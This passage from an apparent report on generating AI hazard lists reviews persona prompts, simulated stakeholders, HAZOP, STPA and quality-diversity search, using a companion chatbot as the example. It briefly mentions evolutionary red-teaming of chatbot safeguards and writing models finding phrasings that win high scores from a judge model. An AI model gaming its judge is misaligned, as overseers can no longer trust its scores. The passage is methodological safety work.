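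These results are hard to reconcile with the ranking above. The recycling data came from a small set of ideas by an older model, and the embeddings may have picked up phrases that a persona adds to every answer. The task may matter too, because who people are affects what they want from a fitness product more than which materials they throw away. Personas may therefore work best for hazards that depend on the user, such as emotional dependence, and add less for technical faults. None of these studies tested this, but a team can by comparing lists written with and without personas.

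The poor results from expert personas are easier to explain. A request for hazards already leads a model toward the topics experts write about, so telling it to be an AI safety expert hardly changes its answers.

### How unusual should the prompt be?

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether more unusual personas and constraints would produce more varied ideas, using five levels of each. Each score is how much more similar the ideas were, on average, than the students' ideas, so zero would match the students.

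| Personas | Gap | Constraints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical first-year business students | 0.088 | Mild: comes in more than one color | 0.053 |
| Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical: can be stacked | 0.082 |
| Students from very different backgrounds | 0.029 | Demanding: must be food-safe | 0.044 |
| Unusual people, such as a falconer | 0.037 | Extreme: fits inside a walnut shell | 0.018 |
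| Impossible characters, such as a sentient cloud | 0.055 | Impossible: runs on happiness | 0.040 |

Personas of varied students did best, though their lead over personas of unusual people was not statistically significant. Stranger personas moved the generated ideas farther from the students' ideas, but the generated ideas then clustered in new places. For a companion chatbot, a night-shift nurse, a divorced father and a teenager who has just changed schools would probably be more useful than a time traveler.

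Extreme but possible constraints came closest to the students. Constraints work by ruling out the easiest answers, and they can do the same for hazards. A team could ask for hazards in which no data leaks, the software works exactly as its designers intended, or the person harmed has never opened the app. Ruling out leaks would remove all thirteen privacy entries from the earlier example, and the model would have to replace them with other hazards. Because any constraint can also exclude serious hazards, a team should vary the constraints between sessions and also keep a list made without them.

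### Telling a model to leave the usual categories

Carichon and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions. They wrote 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity at a university, and made variants by adding more or less surprising adjectives. They gave the briefs to five models with 25 different prompts. Nineteen prompts followed established creativity methods, such as brainstorming, design thinking and TRIZ, an engineering method for solving technical problems. Two were plain requests. The other four were designed to steer language models away from their most obvious answers, for example by having them list ideas, sort them into categories and then look for ideas outside those categories.

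The novelty score is the distance from each idea to the closest idea that the same model produced from a plain request. The plain prompts scored 0.468 and 0.474 rather than zero because they were also run on the variants with added adjectives. The four design-thinking prompts, which took the model through users' needs and frustrations, scored between 0.464 and 0.477, about the same as the plain prompts. The best of the four prompts written for models scored 0.525 and produced about 24 ideas per answer. One TRIZ prompt scored higher, at 0.542, but produced only nine ideas. On the five most novel ideas in each answer, the prompt written for models scored 0.633 and the TRIZ prompt scored 0.597.

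Carichon and colleagues conclude that a short, explicit instruction to go beyond conventional categories helps more than an elaborate method. Some of the short prompts also asked for wild or playful ideas. They probably succeeded where the "bolder" prompt failed because they applied to a whole list, so the model had its earlier ideas in context and could move away from them.

Novelty also differs from diversity. Ideas can all be unusual and still resemble each other, as the scented products did. When Carichon and colleagues added more surprising adjectives to the briefs, the ideas became more novel but less varied within each list. Similarly, a request for unusual hazards could produce many versions of the same scenario.

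Even with the best prompts, the five models' ideas stayed within a shared range. The researchers see this as a limit on what prompting can do. But their study did not include ideas from people, so it cannot show whether people given the same briefs would have produced more varied ideas.

### Simulated stakeholders for a companion chatbot

Zhou and colleagues built a three-stage system that uses personas to simulate the stakeholders of an AI companion chatbot, meaning the people who affect it or are affected by it, and has them list risks.

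The system begins with a short list of roles, which in one version are developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A model plays each role and names other kinds of people who influence the chatbot or are significantly affected by it. The model then plays those new roles to name more. This process, called snowballing, continues until no new roles appear or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds. Software merges roles with nearly the same meaning. Snowballing can add roles such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist to the list.

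The system then builds a network by linking from each role to the roles it named. After removing weak links and loops, it runs several rounds of brainstorming. In each round, a simulated stakeholder receives the risks its direct predecessors wrote in the previous round and adds its own. Zhou and colleagues tried three layouts. A hierarchy passes risks down from senior roles to junior ones, a random network links roles at random, and a small-world network has tight clusters of related roles with a few links between clusters.

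Finally, the system ranks each risk by the position of the roles that raised it. Degree centrality counts how many links a role has. Closeness centrality measures how few steps separate it from the others. Betweenness centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two other roles:

$$C_{\text{bet}}(s) = \sum_{u \neq s \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{uv}(s)}{\sigma_{uv}}, \qquad \text{Score}(r) = \sum_{s \in S_r} C_{\text{bet}}(s)$$

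Here *σ<sub>uv</sub>* is the number of shortest routes from role *u* to role *v*, *σ<sub>uv</sub>*(*s*) is the number that pass through role *s*, and *S<sub>r</sub>* is the set of roles that raised risk *r*. A parent who connects a cluster of family roles to a cluster of technical ones scores highly, and so do the risks the parent raised.

Each cell in the table gives two scores from 1 to 5. The first combines plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to the product. The second is for novelty.

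| Network and ranking | Five fixed roles | About 30 fixed roles | Snowballing from five | Snowballing from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 3.15 / 2.21 | 3.58 / 2.70 | 3.73 / 2.95 | 3.77 / 3.00 |
| Small-world, degree | 3.26 / 2.17 | 3.78 / 2.95 | 4.05 / 3.18 | 4.01 / 3.22 |
| Small-world, betweenness | 3.19 / 2.36 | 3.73 / 3.12 | 3.99 / 3.48 | 3.94 / 3.42 |
| Small-world, closeness | 3.12 / 2.32 | 3.67 / 2.78 | 3.96 / 3.02 | 3.91 / 3.06 |
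| Random, degree | 3.14 / 2.33 | 3.58 / 2.86 | 3.90 / 3.05 | 3.82 / 3.10 |
| Random, betweenness | 3.07 / 2.38 | 3.51 / 3.02 | 3.78 / 3.22 | 3.75 / 3.28 |
| Random, closeness | 3.06 / 2.19 | 3.48 / 2.72 | 3.76 / 2.95 | 3.68 / 3.00 |

A single model, prompted once as an expert, scored 3.29 and 2.32. Several simulated stakeholders without a network scored 3.72 and 2.98.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the number and range of roles affected novelty more than the choice of network or ranking did, although they emphasize the small-world network and betweenness ranking, which together had the highest novelty. With that combination, snowballing from five roles raised novelty from 2.36 to 3.48. Replacing a random network with a small-world one added only 0.26, and ranking by betweenness instead of degree added 0.30. Five fixed roles did no better overall than the single expert prompt, whatever the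 network. A team without network software could probably get much of the benefit by asking a model who else the product affects, asking those roles the same question, and collecting a list from each.

Snowballing is limited because the same model names the stakeholders and writes the hazards. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to imitate a dead person. If the model never lists that person's relatives as stakeholders, no simulated relative will raise the imitation as a hazard.

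Ranking by position also ignores severity. If only a minor role in the network lists encouragement to self-harm as a risk, that risk could fall below the cutoff while a scaling problem raised by a well-connected manager stays on the list. A team can use the ranking to decide what to read first but should not use it to delete entries.

### Can the scores show new hazards?

The scores are based on the 244 risks from the practitioners' blank-page workshops. Five experts in AI ethics rated those risks. For each risk, software found the five most similar risks from the systems, and the researchers checked by hand whether any matched. They found matches for 108 of the 244 (44%) and used only the matched risks in the evaluation.

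This design cannot show that the system finds hazards people missed, because the evaluation includes a simulated stakeholder's risk only if a practitioner had already raised the same one. A serious hazard that nobody in the workshops had thought of would not affect the scores, and neither would an implausible risk that no practitioner had raised. A high novelty score therefore means that the system found some of the less obvious risks on the practitioners' list.

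Some of the risks that scored as novel are familiar, too. One of the highest-scoring, from the simulated parent, was unhealthy reliance on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm, and it is among the first hazards many people would name for a companion chatbot.

The other 136 practitioner risks had no match in any system's output. The true number of misses may be somewhat lower, since the check looked at only five candidates for each risk. A team that relied on these systems alone could have missed up to 56% of the risks that 45 people found in eight workshops of less than two hours each. Zhou and colleagues do not report this share separately for each arrangement, so readers cannot tell from the scores which arrangement matched the most practitioner risks.

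In a fairer test, experts would rate every risk from both the system and the workshops without knowing its source. Unmatched risks they judged to be real would then count as discoveries.

### Teams that started from a simulated list

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues avoided the matching problem by looking at what people did with the system's output. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in eleven teams. Five teams read a report of risks from the practitioners' workshops, and six read one with the same number of risks from the small-world network. All the teams then made a Futures Wheel, a diagram of the direct consequences of something, then the consequences of those, and so on for three layers.

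Teams that read the network's report listed 21.1 risks on average, and teams that read the practitioners' report listed 15.6. Both groups listed 5.2 direct consequences, so the whole difference came from the second layer (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). Teams with the network's report also listed more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against none). Teams with the practitioners' report listed more risks only in privacy and security (1.5 against 1.0).

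The difference is encouraging, but eleven teams is a small sample, and Zhou and colleagues give no significance test. The reports also differed in style. The practitioners' report contained abstract entries such as "Difficulties in legislating effectively," while the network's used plain sentences about people, such as users taking medicine incorrectly after misunderstanding advice. Readers can more easily ask what happens next when an entry is written plainly, so clearer writing could explain some of the gap.

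No team started from a plain model-written list, so the study can't show whether the stakeholder network added anything that a single well-written prompt would not have. The study also counted risks without rating how serious or distinct they were.

### Stereotyped personas

A simulated stakeholder draws on what people have written about a group as well as what its members have written themselves. Zhou and colleagues warn that such simulations may be caricatures, especially of marginalized communities, and may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or personal experience. They asked the models for risks that *might* affect each group and instructed the merging software to keep minority views in the combined answers. They did not test whether this reduced stereotyping, and list that as future work.

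Stereotypes can narrow a hazard list even when every entry is a real hazard. A model that answers as an 80-year-old might list confusing menus and financial scams but miss the risk that someone uses the chatbot to hide memory loss from their family. The list would then appear to cover older people's concerns, and a reviewer might see less reason to ask actual older people.

More detailed personas may help, because a model given only "an older user" fills in the rest from the most common idea of an older person. But detail also makes a persona influence later answers more strongly, which may be why ordinary personas increased fixation in GPT-4o more than innovator personas did. Several short sessions, each with a different older persona, such as a retired bus driver or a great-grandmother who plays online chess, would avoid relying on a single persona.

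Deng and colleagues describe a persona as a cue that moves the model to a different part of what it has learned, without transferring a person's abilities. A persona does not transfer a person's experience either. An entry labeled "raised by a bereaved user" looks like testimony, but no bereaved user raised it. Zhou and colleagues say that teams must not give such output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders. They recommend using it before a workshop, partly to decide whom to invite. If a simulated mental health worker raises several serious hazards, the team has a reason to invite a real mental health worker.

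## Searching cell by cell: structured grids and quality-diversity search

A persona or a constraint pushes a model away from its usual answers but doesn't determine which subjects it turns to instead. Safety engineers had the same problem with people long before language models existed, so they divided a system into small parts and had a team work through each one, so that no part would be missed because nobody thought of it.

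### Guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a phenol plant. In a HAZOP, a team splits a system into parts, states what each part should do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to it. For example, "no" applied to the flow in a pipe gives "no flow," and the team works out what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

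IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, calls these deviations "triggering devices" for the team's imagination. They also work outside chemical plants. This invented table applies the seven usual guide words to one task of a companion chatbot, comforting a distressed user.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
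| No | No comfort | An outage leaves a user alone in a crisis |
| More | Too much comfort | The user stops turning to friends |
| Less | Too little comfort | A stock phrase makes the user feel dismissed |
| As well as | Comfort plus something else | The chatbot adds an offer for a premium plan |
| Part of | Only some of the comfort | The chatbot is kind but never mentions a helpline |
| Reverse | The opposite of comfort | The chatbot encourages self-harm |
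| Other than | Something else entirely | The chatbot treats the crisis as role-play |

The table's seven entries give seven different hazards, but they cover only one part of the system, which the team chose. IEC acknowledges that selecting the properties to examine is partly subjective. A team that examined only conversations would miss grief over the service closing, because nobody would have listed "the service stays open" as something the app should do.

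Critics of HAZOP have long worried that its orderly format hides such gaps. Primatech, a process safety company, lists a "deceptive sense of security" among the method's weaknesses. Stevens and Beall (2007), in *Making HAZOP the Method of Choice for Identification of Process Plant Hazards*, note that some firms treat it as a gold standard, even though it can be far from comprehensive when a team lacks rigor or independence.

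The results also depend on the people applying the guide words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts a software version of HAZOP to a medical robot and notes that its method works only if analysts think creatively. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses that dependence to test decision-makers, who get 90 minutes and six adapted guide words, including "Deferred" and "Assumed," to find objections that nobody has recorded yet. They work without automated help, so a model's usual answers can't shape what they find.

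### Slots for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each command in the diagram is a control action. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give four ways a control action can be unsafe. Suppose the chatbot app can pause a conversation that has gone on too long:

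| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The app doesn't pause a user who has been talking for twenty hours |
| Given | The app pauses while a user is describing a suicide plan |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The app first pauses after the user has missed a week of work |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pause lasts all night, when the user has nobody else to talk to |

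Leveson and Thomas require every entry to state the context that makes the action unsafe, so a vague entry such as "harm to mental health" would not qualify. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a formal structure for the next step, in which analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. The structure is meant partly to help reviewers find gaps.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with HAZOP and other older methods, STPA found every scenario the others did and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. They promote the method, though, and their handbook leaves out references to other work.

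### Why a full grid proves little

STPA suits a language model because ordinary software can create the slots, so the model only has to fill them. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that does this in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with a concrete unsafe action or explain why none applies.

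Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design, because a tool that writes safety analyses can itself cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a control structure that produced 156 slots, then filled them all. They point out that the software guarantees this, so it isn't a finding about the model. They consider it more informative that each of the 15 hazards had at least one unsafe action linked to it, which the software does not force, although the model had also written those hazards.

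The number of slots depends on how many control actions the model lists, and software can't create a slot for an action the model omits. When Claude Sonnet 4 analyzed the same tool, its control structure produced 224 slots. Either Opus left out some control actions or Sonnet divided them more finely, and the grids don't show which.

Tetteh and colleagues also ran models from five companies on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The software made four slots per control action, so dividing a model's total slots by four gives the number of actions it listed. The software also wrote one safety constraint for each slot that applied, so subtracting the constraints from the total slots gives roughly how many slots the model left without an unsafe action.

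| Model | Slots per system | Control actions per system | Slots with no unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 | 5 |

All five models filled every slot in their grids, but the largest grids had four times as many slots as the smallest. An engineer who received only GPT-4o's analysis would see no empty slots and no sign that another model had found 35 more control actions per system. The extra actions may not all matter. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers score the analyses, so it is unknown how many of the 183 slots describe real dangers.

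The last column shows that GPT-4o marked about a fifth of its slots as not applicable, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked about 3% and Claude Opus 4.8, analyzing the tool itself, marked none. Opus's 156 slots came from 39 control actions. Leveson and Thomas say that the fourth type of unsafe action applies only to actions that last for some time, and it would be surprising if all 39 did. Opus may therefore have written something plausible in slots that should have stayed empty.

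### Quality-diversity search, step by step

HAZOP and STPA stop once each slot has an answer. Quality-diversity search keeps looking for better ones. It keeps the best item found in each of many different categories, instead of the best items overall. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight, including the fastest tall, heavy one. It works as follows:

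1. Choose a measure of quality and a few axes, and divide each axis into bands or categories. Each combination is a cell.
2. Make some candidates at random, then score each one and work out which cell it belongs in.
3. Put each candidate in its cell. If the cell already has an occupant, keep the one with the higher score.
4. Pick an occupant at random and make a changed copy of it, or combine it with another occupant.
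5. Score the new candidate and place it by the same rule, even if it belongs in a different cell from the one it came from.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 lets a good candidate in one cell lead to a good candidate in another. For example, a changed copy of "thieves steal the chat logs," from a cell for harm to users, might read "a thief finds a partner's diagnosis in the chat logs," which belongs in a cell for harm to partners. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching each one separately.

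They also explain that the method is unnecessary if someone can go straight to each cell, because they could then work through the cells in order. With robots, nobody can tell in advance which blueprint will produce a given height and weight, so the search has to try blueprints and see which cell each one falls into.

Researchers judge such searches with two numbers. If there are *M* cells and *q(x)* is the quality of item *x*, the share of cells filled and the quality-diversity score are

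$$F = \frac{\text{cells with an occupant}}{M}, \qquad QD = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \max_{x \in \text{cell } k} q(x)$$

where an empty cell adds nothing to the score. Papers on these searches usually call *F* "coverage," but it only measures how much of the grid has entries. A hazard list could fill every cell and still miss most of the hazards on a reference list.

### A language model as writer and judge

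It is harder to write a formula for whether a story is a romance than to have a computer measure a robot's height. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models both to write texts and to judge them. The program prompts a model with existing texts to write a new one like them. It then prompts a model to judge whether the new text is good, and the probability of "yes" rather than "no" becomes the quality score. It places the text on an axis in the same way, for example by asking whether the ending is happy or tragic. The text enters the grid only if it fills an empty cell or scores higher than the text already there.

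The tests used opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician, with 2,000 rounds per run and five runs per method. The search scored significantly higher on quality-diversity than four simpler methods, including one that kept only the best texts regardless of category.

Human raters saw much less difference. They read a sample of texts from each method without knowing which method had produced them, and Bradley and colleagues calculated a score from their ratings. The search scored 0.772, and repeatedly sampling from one fixed prompt scored 0.767. The raters gave the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher marks for quality (4.1 versus 3.9). This is weak evidence either way, because the raters were the researchers themselves and some colleagues, and they read only a few texts per method. Still, most of the search's advantage came from scores given by a model.

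In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five genres by five moods and rated them from 1 to 10, so a perfect grid would have scored 250. After 200 rounds, the search scored 130. Rewriting a single starting poem scored 99, and asking for 200 poems with no guidance scored 76. The search still left some cells empty, including limerick cells. Bradley and colleagues then told the model which genre and mood to aim for when it rewrote a poem. With this change, the search did about as well as asking for a new poem of a given genre and mood each time, and did better only with an older version of GPT-4.

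That result matches Mouret and Clune's exception. A model that follows instructions well can generate an answer for a chosen cell directly, because the user can describe the cell in words. A team making a hazard list can ask for "ways the chatbot could cost a user's family money" without waiting for a random change to produce one. The team may need only the grid and a check that each answer belongs in its cell, without the evolutionary part of the search.

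### Newer searches and safety scenarios

In *DEI* (2026), Donaghy and Rastogi had four models search together for programs that fight each other in Core War, a programming game. The mixed team filled 80.6% of the cells and reached a quality-diversity score of 45.90, compared with 63.0% and 20.46 for a single-node search with the same number of model calls. The score rose much more than the share of cells filled, so the average program in a filled cell must have been about 75% better. Donaghy and Rastogi credit the variety of models, but the comparison also changed the number of searches sharing their results. For hazards, the result suggests that giving the same grid to different companies' models may improve the entries more than it fills gaps.

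*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) is closer to hazard finding. When a model wrote software tests, the paper's search produced 34% more edge cases, the unusual situations in which programs tend to fail. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses the approach to create test environments for models that control robots. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers also use it to test chatbots' safeguards, looking for many kinds of weakness instead of repeatedly exploiting the one that works best.

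*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies the direct approach to AI risks. For every pairing of a risk and a type of scenario in its taxonomy, a model writes one test scenario at a high temperature. The model doesn't see the earlier scenarios, because the method's designers expected it to produce minor variations on them. A separate step checks the results for variety. A model writing one long list has to see its earlier entries to avoid repeating them, but this is less necessary with a grid because each pairing gives the model a different subject. Repetition becomes a risk again when a team asks for several entries in the same cell.

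### A grid for the companion chatbot

To show what a grid adds, the table below sorts the invented list of 40 entries from the section on measurement by four affected groups and five harm pathways, which makes 20 cells. Numbers in parentheses show how many entries fall in a cell. The other cells show what a model might write when asked about each one directly.

| | Private information gets out | Attachment and loss | Harmful replies | Money | Imitation |
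|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult users | Privacy leaks (13) | Dependence, withdrawal, grief (14) | Bad medical advice, self-harm (7) | Fraud, pressure to spend (3) | A fake app poses as a user's companion |
| Children | A school reads a pupil's confessions | A child loses patience with real friends | Sexual content (2) | A child buys the companion gifts with a parent's card | Classmates make a cruel copy of a child |
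| Families and partners | The logs reveal a partner's diagnosis | A parent neglects a baby to keep chatting | The chatbot takes the user's side in every quarrel | Household savings go on subscriptions | A dead relative, against the family's wishes (1) |
| People who have never used it | A user pastes in a coworker's messages | *Strangers mourn a chatbot they never met* | The chatbot feeds a grudge against a neighbor | *Restaurants close because users stay home* | A user copies an ex-partner without consent |

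The plain list fills 6 of the 20 cells, or 30%, and 37 of its 40 entries are in the first row. Another 40 entries from the same prompt would mostly fall in those six cells. Searching cell by cell fills all 20. A reviewer would probably reject the two entries in italics, which leaves 18, or 90%.

Some of the new entries, such as the neglected baby, are serious hazards that rewording entries in the first row would not have produced. They are also ordinary hazards that a model could easily name if asked about harm to families, and the simulated stakeholders in the previous section reached similar ones by playing the people concerned. The grid's advantage is that a reviewer can see at a glance which combinations nobody has considered.

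However, the standard keep-the-best rule would be a mistake here. Suppose the judge prefers dependence to both withdrawal and grief, bad medical advice to self-harm, and fraud to pressure to spend. Keeping one entry per cell would then delete four of the ten hazards on the plain list. Measured against the reference list from that section, the plain list's severity-weighted recall would fall from 40% to 24%, mostly because it would lose self-harm.

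Keeping only the best entry in each cell suits an engineer who wants only the fastest robot of each size. A safety team can use the same grid but keep every distinct hazard a reviewer accepts, and use the nearly empty cells to decide what to ask about next.

### Judges that prefer the familiar

Even without the keep-the-best rule, a model that scores entries can influence the search. Bradley and colleagues found that their judge's quality ratings mostly matched people's, but less so for texts that the judge gave nearly perfect scores. They suspect that the writing model had found phrasings that earned high scores without being good. A longer search against the same judge has more chances to find such phrasings.

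With hazards, a judge could also favor typical answers, as human raters do. It might score "users become dependent" above "a school reads a pupil's confessions" because it sounds more like an AI risk. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models as judges in the hope that their blind spots differ, but this helps less if the models share them. It is safer to use the judge to check that an entry belongs in its cell and could really happen, and to let people decide how important it is.

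### Pressure to fill every cell

Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty because nothing can fit it, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to find something that would. It is up to the team to work out which reason applies, and they can easily overlook that question once a model has filled the cell with the mourning strangers.

The quality-diversity score makes this worse, because any entry with a positive rating raises it. If a judge gives 7 out of 10 to each of the 18 acceptable entries in the chatbot grid and 3 to each of the two rejected ones, the score is 132 with the rejected entries and 126 without them.

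Letting the model answer "none" may not be enough, since Tetteh and colleagues allowed it and Claude Opus 4.8 never gave that answer. A team can also ask, in a fresh session, for the chain of events behind each entry and whether any step is implausible. A person should also check the cells marked "none," because a wrong "none" hides a hazard more thoroughly than a weak entry does.

### Axes that can change

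The chatbot grid covers only harms to users, their families and people who never used the app. Employees who read disturbing conversations all day to check for abuse don't fit clearly in any row, so a model working through the grid would probably never mention them. The grid also leaves out when a harm occurs, so a team might miss problems that appear only after years of use.

Bradley and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their program varied only the qualities they had specified, so a search over genres would not explore whether a story was in the first or third person. Axes could also distort the results. When one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

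One simple remedy is to use several grids. The second could have stages of the service's life (launch, growth, a change of owner, closure) on one axis and how long a harm takes to appear on the other. Grief would then have an obvious place. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and divides them later, which would let a team split "adult users" into smaller groups once that row became crowded.

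A model can suggest the axes too. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes candidate axes and the program explores them in turn, without choosing the same one twice. The paper reports that plausible axes are easy to get, but axes that lead to useful variety are hard to find. A team can test proposed axes by filling a small grid for each pair and keeping the pairs that bring up hazards missing from the others.

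In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) tried an even simpler version with a single axis. A model named 100 concepts for a recipe book in one answer, then wrote ten recipes for each. The resulting 1,000 recipes scored 47.0% on a measure of coverage. The score was 35.1% when the model wrote one recipe at a time and could see all the earlier titles, and 13.1% with separate requests.

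Farmer ran each method once with one model and did not judge the recipes' quality. The average distance between recipes was 0.564 with concepts, compared with 0.671 for 168 recipes written by people, so letting the model choose the categories did not make its recipes as varied as people's. For a hazard list, the equivalent would be to ask the model for 30 kinds of harm, have someone add any missing kinds, and then ask for hazards of each kind.

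Other methods drop the axes and keep any item that is different enough from the ones already chosen. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used distances between embeddings to pick about 300,000 distinct scenarios for testing the rules that AI companies write for their models. But in one pair shown at a distance of 0.6, both scenarios had a manager asking how to tell employees about bad financial news. A person listing hazards might well count them as one item.

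*QD-Rec* (2026), a system that searches for recommendations, uses a language model to decide whether each candidate is new. Its archive kept growing throughout the run, but measured diversity barely changed after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because the new entries were distinct ideas in areas the archive already covered. A team using this method for hazards should record how many new entries fall outside the existing groups. If the list keeps growing but that number stays at zero, the search needs a new axis, preferably one suggested by a person.

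## Combining people and models without narrowing either

People can add hazards and categories that a model leaves out, but in many teams they read the model's list before thinking about the product themselves. Someone who opens a list with thirteen privacy leaks for a companion chatbot may spend the afternoon improving them instead of looking for other kinds of hazards. A team can reduce this effect by changing who works first and what the model does, though most of the evidence comes from doctors and writers, not safety engineers.

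### What reviewers catch

Psychologists describe two ways a finished answer affects its reader. In anchoring, the first answer a person sees pulls their later decisions toward it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7%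 and 19.8%.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check numbers that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted errors in these numbers. Participants corrected 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what to count. The 31% figure probably reflects a single table.

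Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right number themselves, so a team that makes reviewers fill in a full risk assessment for each hazard they add will probably get fewer additions.

Both experiments concern wrong entries, but a missing hazard gives the reviewer nothing to check.

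Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models how reviewers come to overlook hazards missing from an AI's list. The competence shadow is the narrowing of people's reasoning when they work from the AI's output. Siddique attributes this narrowing to four effects and assigns each a number for how much of the reviewer's ability remains.

| Effect | Example for the companion chatbot | Share that remains |
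|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The list is about data and bad replies, so harm to families doesn't come to mind | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the existing entries takes 70% of the reviewer's effort | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The reviewer drops 30% of their own ideas because the model didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers see how fast the model is and cut the schedule by 40% | 0.6 |

Multiplying these numbers leaves the reviewer with about 10% of their normal chance of finding a hazard not on the list. Siddique chose the numbers to illustrate a moderate case, and nobody has measured them in safety work.

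### Four working orders

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work:

- **Model first:** the model writes the list and people check it.
- **Separate lists:** people and the model work without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst merges them.
- **Clerical help:** people find all the hazards, and the model only does tasks such as formatting and filling in templates.
- **People first:** people write a list, and the model then looks for gaps in it.

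For the model-first order, the expected share of hazards on the final list is

$$Q = q_m + (1 - q_m)\left[1 - (1 - a\,\gamma\,q_p)^k\right]$$

Here *q<sub>m</sub>* and *q<sub>p</sub>* are the shares of hazards that the model and a person would each find alone, *k* is the number of reviewers, *γ* is the time effect, and *a* is the product of the other three effects, 0.168. The formula assumes that reviewers keep every real hazard the model found and add any missing hazard that at least one of them notices.

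In Siddique's example, a person alone finds 0.85 of the hazards and the model alone finds 0.65. One reviewer checking the model's list notices each missing hazard with a probability of 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.086. The checked list therefore covers 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or about 0.68, which is much less than the person finds alone. Siddique's coverage figures for the other orders of work are 0.88 for separate lists, 0.84 for clerical help and 0.90 for people first.

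Some of the arithmetic needs correcting. Siddique works out how good a model must be for one person checking its list to do as well as that person alone, and prints 0.74. The paper's own formula gives about 0.84:

$$q_m \ge \frac{q_p(1 - a\gamma)}{1 - a\gamma q_p} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.899}{1 - 0.086} \approx 0.84$$

A team that trusted the printed figure could adopt a model that finds 74% of the hazards and end up with a checked list that covers 76%.

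The comparison between orders is also uneven. The 0.88 for separate lists comes from three analysts and a model, while the baseline is one analyst. Three analysts without a model already reach 0.878 by the same formula. Only the model-first figure includes the 40% cut in time. The table recalculates each order for one person, first with full time and then with 60% of it.

| Working order | Siddique's figure | One person, full time | One person, 60% of the time |
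|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Model first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Separate lists | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Clerical help | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| People first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With full time, starting from the model's list is by far the worst choice. With 60% of the time, it does about as well as the people-first order and much better than a rushed person alone. Separate lists score highest in the 60% column, even though only their formula subtracts 0.12 for hazards that everyone misses. Without that deduction, they would score about 0.95 with full time and 0.83 with 60%. On these assumptions, protecting the team's time matters as much as choosing the order.

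The gap between the two orders also shrinks as models improve. If the model alone found 0.90 of the hazards, the checked list would reach 0.91 and the people-first list 0.92. These formulas assume that the model and the person miss hazards independently, so both figures would be lower if they tended to miss the same ones.

### Experiments on who goes first

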